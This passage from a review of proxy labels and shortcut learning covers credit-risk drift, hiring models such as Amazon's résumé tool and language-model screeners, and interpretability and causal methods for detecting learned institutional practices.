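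Breeden's explanation for this large gain is doubtful. H is the same for every loan in a given month, so it can't help rank borrowers within that month. Breeden therefore attributes the gain to training, in which the adjusted model separates borrowers' credit quality from the effects of pandemic conditions. But the gain appeared whichever years a model was trained on, including 2016–2017, before the pandemic.

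The test itself may explain this result. Breeden gave the models the true value of H for each test month. If the Gini pools all the months, a model can score well by ranking loans in bad months above loans in good ones, much as the pneumonia network could rank X-rays by hospital. This would not help a lender choose between two applicants on the same day. Calculating the Gini separately for each month would show whether this happened.

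The method also can't undo the reporting rule's effect on individual records. Forbearance hid missed payments only for borrowers who enrolled and stopped paying, while H shifts everyone's risk equally. The method can correct a month's overall default rate, but it can't identify which of the "current" borrowers had not paid.

In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) ask how a lender would notice that its labels had changed. They define supervision drift as a change between contexts in P(y | x, c), the probability of label y for a borrower with features x in context c. A context can be a year or a type of loan. They trained three kinds of model on 134,804 loans made in 2013 through LendingClub, a US online lender, and tested them on 293,057 loans from 2016. They fixed their thresholds and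 rules of interpretation before looking at the results, to avoid choosing an explanation to fit them.

The models ranked the 2016 borrowers by risk slightly better than held-out borrowers from 2013, and the best model's AUROC rose from 0.652 to 0.659. Models trained on 2016 loans scored only 0.008 to 0.016 higher on the same test, so there was little new to learn about borrowers' relative risk. But the predicted probabilities of default were far too low, because the recorded default rate had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%. The average gap between predicted and observed rates was 7 to 8 percentage points. Adding the same constant to every borrower's log odds removed between 64% and 93% of that error. A lender that monitored only AUROC would have missed the error and underpriced its loans.

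The researchers also tested the audit's sensitivity by altering some of the 2016 labels according to a rule based on borrowers' debts and credit scores, then checking whether the comparison with newly trained models detected the changes. It did so clearly only when they changed 9.2% of the labels, and then only for one kind of model. It missed changes of 1.5% and 4.6%. A reporting rule that falsified one label in 25 could therefore pass this audit, particularly since the models were weak predictors.

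The audit also could not establish why the default rate rose. Borrowers may have become riskier, or LendingClub may have attracted different ones. Or the rise could come from the dataset, which includes only loans that had already reached a final status. Suppose that of 100 recent loans, 15 have defaulted, 20 have been paid off early and 65 are still being repaid on time. Dropping the unfinished loans leaves 15 defaults among 35, a rate of 43%, although the rate among all 100 might end up at 15% or a little more.

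The 2016 loans had less time to finish than the 2013 loans, which could have inflated the 2016 default rate. Shoeibi and colleagues could not check this because the data include neither the length of each loan nor the date its status was last recorded. Causal methods for tracing a shift to its source would also need this information.

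## Hiring models trained on past hiring decisions

Like lenders, employers see results only for the people they accept. A lender's records at least show whether those people repaid, but the label in a hiring dataset is usually the employer's own decision about whether to interview, hire or promote someone. That decision is a proxy label for how well the person would do the job. A model that predicts it accurately may have learned what good workers have in common, or only what the employer's recruiters tend to like.

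Performance ratings don't fully solve this, because managers assign them. Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2023) warn in *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* that errors in such labels can be larger for some groups than others, and that biased decisions early in hiring distort the samples available at later stages.

### Three ways to label an applicant

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) studied 88,666 applications to a large US company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science between January 2016 and April 2019. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on the online application alone. The company hired about one in ten of the people it interviewed.

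A developer can train a model to predict the interview decision, for which every applicant has a label. The developer can also train a model to predict hiring, either by counting everyone without an interview as not hired or by using only the people who had an interview.

Suppose a company receives 500 applications from graduates of universities its recruiters know and 500 from graduates of universities they don't. It interviews 40 people from the first group and hires four, and interviews 10 from the second and hires one. A model trained to predict interviews gives the first group an 8% chance and the second 2%. A model trained to predict hiring, with everyone who wasn't interviewed counted as not hired, gives them 0.8% and 0.2%. Both models score the first group four times as high as the second. A third model, trained only on the people interviewed, scores the groups equally because the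 company hired 10% of the interviewees from each.

Li and colleagues chose the third option because the other two do not separate a recruiter's decision from the quality of that decision. The third option has the same weakness as a model trained only on approved loans, because recruiters may have interviewed only exceptional people from unfamiliar universities.

The researchers also trained a model to imitate recruiters' decisions about whom to interview. Its AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.64 for their model that predicted hiring. A developer comparing these scores would prefer the imitator, but the interviewees it rated highly were no more likely to be hired than the others, and perhaps slightly less likely.

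The company assigned applications to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others. The few people whom strict recruiters let through did no better at interview than those whom lenient recruiters let through, though they should have if recruiters could spot strong applicants. This is evidence against explaining the earlier result by saying that recruiters had already screened out all the weak applicants.

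### Amazon's résumé models

*Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, describes the best-known case of a model that learned an employer's habits. In 2014 an Amazon team began building software to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The team trained it on résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. They built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and taught each to recognise about 50,000 terms from past résumés.

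By 2015 the company had realised that the system did not treat men and women alike for software and other technical jobs. It penalised résumés that contained the word "women's", as in the name of a women's chess club, and marked down graduates of two all-women's colleges. The models gave little weight to skills that most applicants shared, such as coding in various programming languages, and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

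Dastin does not say what outcome the models predicted, so the cause of the penalty is uncertain. Suppose 800 men and 200 women apply, and the company hires 5% of each. Nothing in those rates would lead a model that predicts hiring to penalise "women's", even though most applicants are men. Hiring 5% of the men and 2% of the women could, whether the difference came from prejudice or from the applicants' experience. But a model that scores résumés by their resemblance to those of past hires would favour men's vocabulary even at equal hiring rates, because 40 of the 50 people hired are men.

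Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the terms it had found, but the models could still discriminate in other ways, because someone listing gendered words would think of "women's" but probably not of a verb like "executed". The networks that predicted beer drinking from knee X-rays had the same problem. When researchers blocked one cue, the networks used another.

The evidence has serious limits. Dastin relied on five anonymous sources familiar with the project, and outsiders have no published model or data to check. Amazon said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates", though it did not dispute that recruiters had looked at its recommendations. The sources also said the models often recommended unqualified people and gave almost random results, so bias was not the only reason Amazon disbanded the team.

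If the account is right, the models learned a pattern that had persisted for years rather than a change that happened at a particular time, so a temporal split would probably not have revealed it.

### Interviewing people the model is unsure about

A screening model also affects what an employer can learn next. If it never recommends theatre graduates, the company can't find out how they would do. Li and colleagues tested a remedy by comparing an ordinary model with one that deliberately explores. Both started with applications from 2016 and 2017, then selected people from the 2018–2019 applicants. After every 100 applicants, the researchers retrained each model on the results of those it had selected and the company had actually interviewed.

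The ordinary model ranks people by their predicted chance of being hired. The exploring model adds a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance + 1.96 × √((x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄)).

Here x is the applicant's features, x̄ is their average in the training data, and V adds up how far people in those data differ from the average. With one feature and 100 people who typically differ from the average by 1, V is 100. For an applicant who differs by 2, the square root is then 2/10, or 0.2. With 400 such people it falls to 0.1, so the bonus shrinks as the company learns more.

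| Who selects the interviewees | Share hired after interview | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Ordinary model | 32% (estimate) | 4.2% |
| Exploring model | 27% (estimate) | 24.3% |

The two estimates give extra weight to interviewed people who resemble those the models would choose. They rely on the assumption that recruiters did not act on useful information missing from the data. The comparison of strict and lenient recruiters supports this assumption, but neither model has selected anyone for a real interview.

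Both models seem to have done much better than the recruiters, even though they learned from the same company's decisions. They could use results from the second stage of hiring to correct the first, but had nothing to correct the second. If interviewers favour a certain kind of person, both models will learn to favour the same kind, and exploration will only send more applicants to the same interviewers.

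The researchers could not train a model on performance instead, because only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants from 2016 and 2017 had job ratings. Among a small group of rated employees, those the imitator scored highly were less likely to get a top rating. The ordinary and exploring models showed no such negative relation. The group is too small and selective for these results to be strong evidence.

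Exploration could also help a model detect changes in applicants' success rates. In a simulation of a change more extreme than real ones usually are, the researchers gradually raised the success rate of Black applicants until all of them would be hired, and left everyone else's unchanged. The exploring model detected the change much sooner. The ordinary model eventually caught up, but it rarely selected Black applicants, so it had few chances to correct its outdated estimates.

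### Cover letters before and after ChatGPT

New AI tools changed how applicants could write their letters. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and in April 2023 Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short jobs, introduced a tool that writes an application letter with one click. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted there between January 2021 and July 2024. They used a language model to grade letters from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely they engaged with the job post.

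Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on an application tended to write higher-scoring letters and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. For jobs that paid between $30 and $250, an increase of one standard deviation in the letter's score, about three points, improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as a $26 cut in price. By the spring of 2024, an increase of one standard deviation was worth only $15. The score was no longer reliable evidence of effort and no longer predicted five-star work, though the time a worker spent on the application still predicted it almost as well as before.

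Suppose the platform had trained a screening model on jobs from before ChatGPT. In those data, each extra point on the letter went with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of a five-star result. The average letter scored 5.2 at the time, and the average letter from the platform's tool later scored 11.9. The model would therefore rate a typical user of the tool about 12 percentage points more likely to succeed, largely because they used the tool. Galdin and Silbert did not train their own measure of letters on earlier successful applications for a related reason, that the features that predicted success depended on the market of that period.

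Training on both periods together could create a different error, though nobody seems to have tested this. Average applications per job rose from 29 to 63, and an application's chance of success fell by more than half. The average letter also grew from 89 words to 111. A model that isn't given dates could learn that a long letter makes hiring less likely, when length partly shows which period the letter comes from, like the form field in the billing example.

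Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, looked more closely at how employers reacted, using 5.8 million applications from 2023. After the tool's launch, the link between a tailored letter and a callback (a private message from the employer) weakened by 52%, and the link with a job offer disappeared. Employers could not see who had used the tool, and the link with callbacks weakened by 36% even for letters written without it. A worker's reputation on the platform became 22% more important for callbacks. These are before-and-after comparisons, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the tool launched, so the tool may not explain all of the change.

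A model retrained on the later decisions would learn this reaction. It would favour established workers over newcomers more than the old model did, even if newcomers were as capable as before.

The change's effect on who got the work is less clear. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which letters carried no information, and found that employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or job completion. The two results are compatible, because the simulation predicts a fall of only 1.5% in overall hiring, and the totals don't show which workers got the jobs.

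### Language models as screeners

Employers now also use general-purpose language models to screen applicants. These models can respond to how an application was written even if they haven't trained on the employer's past decisions. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had 11 models write a letter for each of 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, then had nine of those models score the letters. Because the candidate stays the same while the writer changes, the study directly tests whether a screener uses the writer's style, much like scanning the same tissue on several machines.

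The screeners gave the lowest scores to letters from two small models that an applicant could run on a laptop for free. In the worst pairing, about two of 25 well-matched candidates lost their places to weaker ones because of the model that wrote their letters. Score differences between writers were mostly smaller when screeners also saw the candidate's CV.

Some screening models also tended to choose their own writing over people's. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) tested this with 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were common, replacing only the summary at the top with an AI version. According to Pagan and colleagues, earlier work found that screeners chose their own versions over human ones 67% to 82% of the time. An employer that switches to a different screening model could therefore abruptly change who gets an interview. If it later trains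 a model on those interviews, the date of the switch will matter as much as a change of scanner does in hospital data.

### Why employers' records are hard to study

There is much less direct evidence about hiring models than about medical models. None of these studies trained a screening model on an employer's records from before a change with a known date and tested it on later records, as researchers did with the Boston hospital's new software. The Freelancer.com studies measured a change in what letters indicate about applicants, but the effect of that change on a screening model is inferred.

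Researchers can share MIMIC, but employers rarely release their hiring records. The company that Li and colleagues studied remains anonymous, and Freelancer.com did not let Galdin and Silbert publish its actual hiring rates. In *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019) had to rely on what companies that sell hiring algorithms chose to disclose. Résumés are also hard to anonymise, and an employer that published its decisions might give rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit.

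Full access would still leave few outcomes to study. The company in *Hiring as Exploration* hired only about 0.6% of its applicants, or roughly 500 people in more than three years, and it could observe job performance only for those it hired. A hospital, by contrast, usually knows which of its patients died there.

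## What interpretability methods can find

Most of the tests described so far began with a suspicion. Badgeley and colleagues, for example, could match hip X-rays by scanner because they thought of the scanner and the hospital had recorded it. Interpretability methods examine what a trained model has learned. On the evidence so far, they are much better at confirming a suspected practice than at revealing one that nobody had thought to check, though the possibility of such discoveries is part of their appeal.

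An unsuspected practice is easiest to find when every input has a name. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model by Deasy and colleagues that predicted death in intensive care from MIMIC records, without anyone selecting the variables beforehand. A closer look showed that a visit from a priest strongly predicted imminent death. As with asthma in the additive model's curves, nobody had to suspect this link in advance to find it. Pixels and a neural network's internal numbers have no such names, so researchers need other ways to work out what they mean.

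### Information that a model holds but ignores

The probes that researchers train on a model's representations are often logistic regressions. If h is the list of numbers that the model computes for a patient, a probe for a new scanner estimates

P(new scanner | h) = σ(w · h + b),

where σ turns any number into a probability, and training sets the weights w and the constant b.

A probe can identify the scanner even when the model ignores it in making a diagnosis. Suppose the model's internal representation, h, has two numbers, one for a shadow on the lung and one for the scanner, and the model's disease score is 2 × shadow + 0 × scanner. A probe would identify the scanner perfectly, but changing the scanner number would never change the diagnosis.

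Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, found something close to this in real networks. They trained a network to detect pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, on about 10,000 chest X-rays. Nearly all the patients with effusion were women and nearly all those without it were men. On a balanced test set, the network's accuracy was only 26% for the worst of the four combinations of sex and diagnosis. A network trained on balanced data did much better, but a probe for sex scored almost the same on both (AUROC 0.924 on the biased network and 0.909 on the balanced one). The gap was wider for another type of network (0.877 against 0.758), so the probe's score was somewhat informative, but it was a poor guide to which network relied on sex.

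Researchers can only probe for something they have labels for. Dates partly get around this limit, because most hospitals record them for everything. If a probe can tell 2007 patients from 2009 patients, something changed between those years, even if nobody yet knows what. The change might be in the patients rather than the hospital. A failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent, since it may be there in a form that a simple classifier can't read.

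### The hospital tag in the corner

An attribution map colours each part of an image according to its influence on the prediction. The simplest kind calculates how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. If a network relies on a scanner's marker in the corner, the map should highlight that corner.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether post hoc explanations can reveal a shortcut to someone who doesn't know what to look for. They planted shortcuts in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. For example, they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, then trained a network to estimate bone age. Other planted signals were stripes or a blurred background. They called a network reliant if adding the signal to other images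 changed more than 85% of its predictions to the class paired with that signal, and normal if every signal they tested changed fewer than 10%.

On the similarity scale used to compare the maps, unrelated images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. For tagged hand X-rays, maps from the network that relied on the tag scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against an ideal map that highlights only the tag. Maps from the normal network, which ignored the tag, still scored between 0.46 and 0.61. Someone who saw the tag highlighted could therefore wrongly conclude that a normal model relied on it. The maps did worse with the blurred background, which has no distinct object to highlight.

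Someone who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this person, but their results are less clear. For three of the four mapping methods, maps from the tag-reliant and normal networks had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 on untagged hand X-rays, which is weak by the paper's own rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. But a hospital checking one model has no normal network to compare it with.

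They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Some saw attribution maps. Others saw concept scores, which measure how strongly a prediction depends on a user-defined concept, such as stripes. A third group saw the training images that had most influenced a prediction, and a control group saw only the predictions. The table gives the median answer, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

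| What people saw | Normal model, no warning | Reliant model, no warning | Normal model, warned about shortcuts | Reliant model, warned about shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Explanations lowered the median rating of the reliant model from 4 to 3, which indicates more hesitation but not rejection. Only people who had been warned and saw concept scores rejected it. Someone also has to name a concept before it can be scored, so the scores helped people confirm a problem they already suspected.

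This study is now dated, and its networks were small. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) soon proposed a different way of scoring explanations and concluded, more hopefully, that some of them may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. In at least one well-known success, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) grouped similar attribution maps from a whole dataset and found that a classifier was recognising horses partly by a source tag that nobody had planted in the photographs. Sorting many maps at once seems a better way to find unexpected shortcuts than examining them one by one.

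### Clinicians and a model that looked at bones

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether clinicians would notice a bad explanation that a developer had missed. Their randomised study ran from April 2022 to January 2023 and included 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Participants read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They saw two cases without AI and six with it, and the researchers had deliberately biased the AI's predictions in three of those six.

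One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the model's heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, well away from the lungs. About half of the study's participants saw heatmaps along with the predictions.

Without AI, participants were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model's predictions raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 with them. The biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 with them. This last difference, 2.3 points in favour of heatmaps, could easily be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2.

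The result is discouraging because the heatmaps highlighted the fault. But the participants had to diagnose a few patients quickly, and a developer who saw hundreds of maps with bright collarbones might well have become suspicious. Later evidence on doctors is also discouraging. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% when they also saw an attribution map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. The study tested whether maps improve accuracy in general, which is easier to show than whether they expose a shortcut.

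### Comparing three models at once

OSCAR, a method Achara and colleagues published in December 2025, replaces visual inspection with a statistical test. It compares the audited model with two others: one trained for the same task on balanced data, and one that predicts the suspected attribute, which was sex in their experiments.

The method divides every image into the same regions, such as a grid of squares. For each model and each test image, it ranks the regions by their average attribution, then takes the median rank of each region over all the images. This gives one ranking of regions per model. The key figure is a partial correlation,

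ρ = corr(e_audited, e_sex),

where each e is what remains of a model's ranking after subtracting the part that the balanced model's ranking predicts. A high value means that the audited model looks where the sex model looks, beyond what the medical task would explain.

For the biased effusion networks, ρ was between 0.90 and 0.92 for one type of network and between 0.76 and 0.80 for the other. It fell towards zero as the researchers made the training data more balanced, while the probe's score on the same images changed much less. ρ is therefore a better test of reliance than a probe. It is still only a correlation, because two models can respond to the same region for different reasons. Reducing the influence of the suspicious regions raised worst-group accuracy from 21% to 75% on a task with photographs of faces. It barely helped on chest X-rays, perhaps because signs of sex are spread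 across the whole image.

OSCAR works without anyone marking the shortcut in the image, even if the shortcut is invisible to the human eye. But researchers have to name the attribute and have it on record for each patient. To audit a practice change, they could replace sex with "before" or "after" the change, and train the balanced model on data with equal disease rates in both periods. They would also need the images to line up, so that the same square covers roughly the same part of the body in each one. That is a reasonable assumption for chest X-rays but not for pathology slides.

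### Splitting the representation in two

Feature disentanglement is meant to prevent the problem during training. It divides the representation into one set of numbers for the disease and another for the confounder, and penalises any statistical dependence between them. Müller and Berens compared several ways of doing this in their 2026 benchmark, *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*.

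One task was again to detect pleural effusion with sex as the confounder. In 95% of the training images, sex and diagnosis followed a fixed pairing. One test set kept the original distribution, and another reversed the training pairing. The researchers also measured how accurately a simple classifier could predict sex from the numbers reserved for the disease, with 50% accuracy being chance.

| Training method | AUROC, original test set | AUROC, reversed pattern | Sex recovered from disease numbers |
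|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Rebalancing only | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |

Rebalancing repeats the images that break the pattern, such as those showing the disease in the sex that rarely has it in the training data. The adversarial method trains the network to make a second classifier fail at recovering the patient's sex. Training can also penalise statistical dependence, measured by distance correlation or mutual information.

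Rebalancing alone did almost as well on the reversed test as the best methods, although sex could still be predicted from its disease numbers 67% of the time. A hospital that only wants accurate predictions may therefore gain little from cleaning the representation further. Full separation was more useful on eye scans, where an artificial image filter simulated a scanner artefact. Rebalancing alone scored 0.90 on the reversed test for that task, and adding distance correlation raised the score to 0.98.

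All these methods need a label for the confounder in the training data, so they can remove a known practice but not discover one. Müller and Berens also warn that a model may switch to another shortcut when one is blocked, as the knee X-ray networks did. Rebalancing works by repeating images that break the pattern, and there would be none if every ill patient came from one hospital and every healthy patient from another.

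### Coders reading a tree of diagnoses

*Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's concepts with a hierarchy that experts already use, by adding up the model's probabilities along the hierarchy's branches. If a model gives 40% to one kind of sinusitis and 35% to another, it gives at least 75% to acute respiratory infections, and its uncertainty is mostly about detail. A model that split its probability between sinusitis and a bone infection would have a more serious problem, because those diagnoses meet only near the top of the hierarchy.

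The researchers also applied the method to a dataset's labels, with no model involved. They counted how often each branch of the ICD-9 hierarchy appeared, and which branches appeared together, in the codes on 3,372 clinical notes from MIMIC-III, an older version of the database. Two professional coders and two ICD specialists from national health organisations then explored the results.

The experts noticed that codes for "other" and "unspecified" conditions appeared together far more often than they thought right. One coder said that "our job is to code to the highest level of specificity" because an insurer is more likely to pay a claim it understands. Good coders would often ask the doctor for the missing detail. The experts worried that a model trained on these labels would learn to overuse the vague codes too. The move to ICD-10 in 2015 was partly meant to make codes more specific, so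 this habit may also have changed then.

In this study, people found an institutional practice through an open-ended search, which few of the other methods have achieved. They could do this because the codes had names and the experts knew how coding is supposed to work. But the finding is only about the data, since the study did not train a model on these labels. It also did not check how many notes contained enough detail for a more specific code.

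### Thousands of features with no labels

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a sum of a few features:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ.

Each d is a fixed pattern of internal numbers, each z is the strength of that pattern in the current record, and b is a constant. There are many patterns, but training forces nearly all the z values to be zero for any one input. Researchers hope that each feature will then stand for one thing that a person can recognise from the records that activate it most. Training needs no labels, so in principle a feature could correspond to a practice that nobody suspected.

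Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, applied sparse autoencoders to FlatASCEND, a small model that predicts the next event in a patient's record. They trained autoencoders at ten points in the model, separately on intensive care records from MIMIC and on outpatient records. Each autoencoder turned 384 internal numbers into 3,072 possible features, with 16 active at a time. On the outpatient records, nearly half of the features at the model's input responded to a single kind of event, while the average feature at the sixth layer responded to about 30 kinds.

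One sixth-layer feature on the MIMIC records combined high troponin with a high white cell count. Another combined three types of sedative and painkiller that patients on ventilators often receive together. The second describes treatment, so it might reflect a hospital's sedation protocol as well as the patient's condition. Sainsbury and colleagues did not test whether any feature varied with the hospital, the period or the workflow.

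Researchers could test whether a feature reflects institutional practice by comparing its average strength between hospitals, or before and after a known date. FlatASCEND has some of the data for this, since it also used records from 208 other hospitals. With 3,072 features and the usual 5% threshold, about 154 would appear to differ by chance alone, so researchers would need a stricter threshold or a second dataset. FlatASCEND's vocabulary of 239 event types would also hide some changes. It merges measurements under common names, so the new item numbers introduced in 2008 probably wouldn't be detectable, though changes in what staff ordered might be.

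The features are not very stable. When the researchers repeated the training from different random starting points, only 21% of the sixth-layer features reappeared. The features also lose information. With the first 48 hours of MIMIC records, the features predicted death with an AUROC of 0.836, compared with 0.914 for the original representation and 0.864 for a simple count of events. With the whole stay, they reached 0.997, but late events revealed the outcome, as codes written after discharge did. A practice the model uses might therefore be hard to find among the features, or appear in one run and not the next.

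In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) designed features to look more like clinical episodes. Each of the 1,280 features has a set of time windows and a short list of measurements, such as several signs of kidney trouble during one night. They trained the features on five kinds of prediction model, using 48-hour records from two versions of MIMIC. A language model labelled the features, and four clinicians gave them average plausibility ratings between 4.07 and 4.40.

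Their main criteria were whether the features mattered to the prediction, matched signs of severe illness, and gave good explanations. None of these criteria tests whether a feature tracks a hospital, period or workflow. The design may even make such a feature harder to find, because training encourages each feature to draw on a single body system, such as the heart or kidneys, whereas new recording software would affect all of them at once. A clinician would also find a feature for the software implausible, although it might be the most important one to know about.

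### Removing the pronouns from a biography

To show that a feature matters, researchers have to change it and see what happens to the prediction. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) did this with a classifier trained on a language model's representations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could succeed by learning gender alone.

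Suppose a biography of a female professor activates a feature for university teaching at strength 2 and one for female pronouns at strength 3. If the classifier's score for "nurse" is

1.2 × pronouns − 1 × teaching,

the result is 3.6 − 2 = 1.6. Any positive score means "nurse", so the answer is wrong. Setting the pronoun feature to zero changes the score to −2, and the classifier correctly answers "professor".

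Marks and colleagues estimated how much each feature affected the classifier's answer and used the estimates to narrow the features to 67, which they then read. They judged 55 of these irrelevant to the profession and set them to zero. On test biographies with both genders in both professions, accuracy rose from about 62% to about 88%. Retraining the classifier without these features raised accuracy to about 93%, roughly what a classifier trained on balanced data achieved.

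This method relied on a person to read a feature and decide whether it belonged, and it needed no gender labels or balanced training data. That makes it one of the more promising ways to catch a shortcut that nobody had listed in advance. But the researchers had built this shortcut themselves, and a pronoun is obviously not a qualification. A feature for blood tests at 4 am would be much harder to judge. It would partly be a sign of illness, and someone who knew nothing about the ward's routine might not realize that it also reflected that routine.

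Sainsbury and colleagues tried one intervention on clinical records, and the result was inconclusive. They suppressed the features for high results on the blood test that measures the effect of warfarin, a drug that slows clotting. This should have weakened the link between the drug and the test. An autoencoder's sum only approximates the model's numbers, so replacing them with it adds errors that can hide the effect of one feature. The researchers therefore kept the original numbers and subtracted only the part due to the chosen features, which reduced this noise about 86-fold. Even so, the effect of the chosen features was not clearly outside the range for random sets of the same size in any of the four experiments.

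### What would show that a model had learned a practice

A convincing demonstration would need a feature that tracks a change in practice, an intervention on that feature, and better results after the change. The pathology robustness index shows that a hospital's signature can organise a representation, but involves no intervention. *Sparse Feature Circuits* reports an intervention and better results, but for gender rather than a practice that changed on a known date. None of these studies combines all three for a hospital, lender or employer.

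Researchers could start with records from before and after a change with a known date, such as the arrival of new software. They would look for a feature whose strength jumps at that date among patients with similar illnesses, and check that it reappears when they retrain the autoencoder. A gradual change would be weaker evidence because the mix of patients can also change gradually. They would then suppress the feature and compare the effect on predictions with the effect of suppressing random features that are active about as often. The edited model should also do better than the original on later patients whose records weren't used to choose the feature.

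Researchers could easily choose the wrong outcome for that last test. In the billing example, the model predicts 12% for patients with the new form field. Without the field, a model trained on both years would predict 9%, which is closer to the true rate of 10% but further from the 12% in the records. The correction would therefore look like a failure if researchers scored it against recorded diagnoses. They would need an outcome that the practice change did not affect, such as a laboratory result from a test that every patient receives.

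## What causal methods can find

A feature inside a model may jump when a hospital changes its practice, but researchers still have to work out whether the new practice or a change in the patients caused the jump. Causal methods estimate what the records would have contained if the practice had stayed the same. Nobody can observe that, so every method relies on some assumption.

### Two hospitals and one new coding rule

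A natural experiment is a change imposed from outside that lets researchers estimate its effect almost as if they had assigned it themselves. Suppose one hospital changes its coding rules on 1 January, and the share of patients with a recorded disease rises from 6% to 12%. At a second hospital, which keeps its old rules, the share rises from 6% to 7%. The difference-in-differences method subtracts one rise from the other:

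(12 − 6) − (7 − 6) = 5 percentage points.

The one-point rise at the second hospital represents the effect of whatever affected both hospitals, such as a bad winter. The other five points are the effect of the new rules, provided that both hospitals would have had the same rise without them. Researchers can't test this assumption directly, but they can check whether the two hospitals' figures changed together in earlier years. The assumption would fail if the first hospital had also opened a clinic for the disease in January, because researchers would mistake the increase from its new patients for an effect of the coding rules.

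The estimate also depends on when coders started to follow the new rules. If they had started in the autumn, the "before" figure might already have been 8%, and the estimate would shrink to three percentage points. The US nursing facilities that Amaravadi and colleagues studied similarly changed their coding a year before their payments changed. The switch to ICD-10 poses a different problem, because every US hospital made it on the same day and none can serve as the comparison. Researchers could instead compare conditions, using those with an exact match between old and new codes as the comparison for those without one.

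The same subtraction can measure the rules' effect on a model's predictions as well as on records. Suppose a developer trained a model before January and hasn't changed it since. If its average predicted risk rises from 6% to 10% at the first hospital and from 6% to 7% at the second, the new rules added three percentage points to its predictions.

Without a natural experiment, researchers have to measure and adjust for every confounder, and they can miss one, such as a billing practice. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* (Doutreligne, Struja and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of albumin, a fluid for patients with sepsis that costs more than the usual salt solutions. Because of the cost, patients who receive albumin are more likely to have a sepsis code on their bill, while among patients on salt solution only the most severe cases get one. A study that selected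 patients by that code would compare typical albumin patients with unusually ill patients on salt solution, which would make albumin look better than it is.

The researchers selected MIMIC patients by the Sepsis-3 definition instead. As they adjusted for more confounders, their estimate approached the result of randomised trials, which had found no average effect on deaths. This is encouraging, but they could check their estimate against those trials, and there is usually no trial of a coding rule.

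### A prescribing rule at a score of 20

Between 2008 and 2014, official guidance recommended that British family doctors prescribe statins to patients with a QRISK score of 20 or more, which meant at least a 20% risk of cardiovascular disease within ten years. A patient who scored 20 was hardly different from one who scored 19, but was more likely to get the drug. Regression discontinuity measures the jump in outcomes at such a threshold, much as Sukul and colleagues measured the jump in recorded diagnoses on 1 January 2011.

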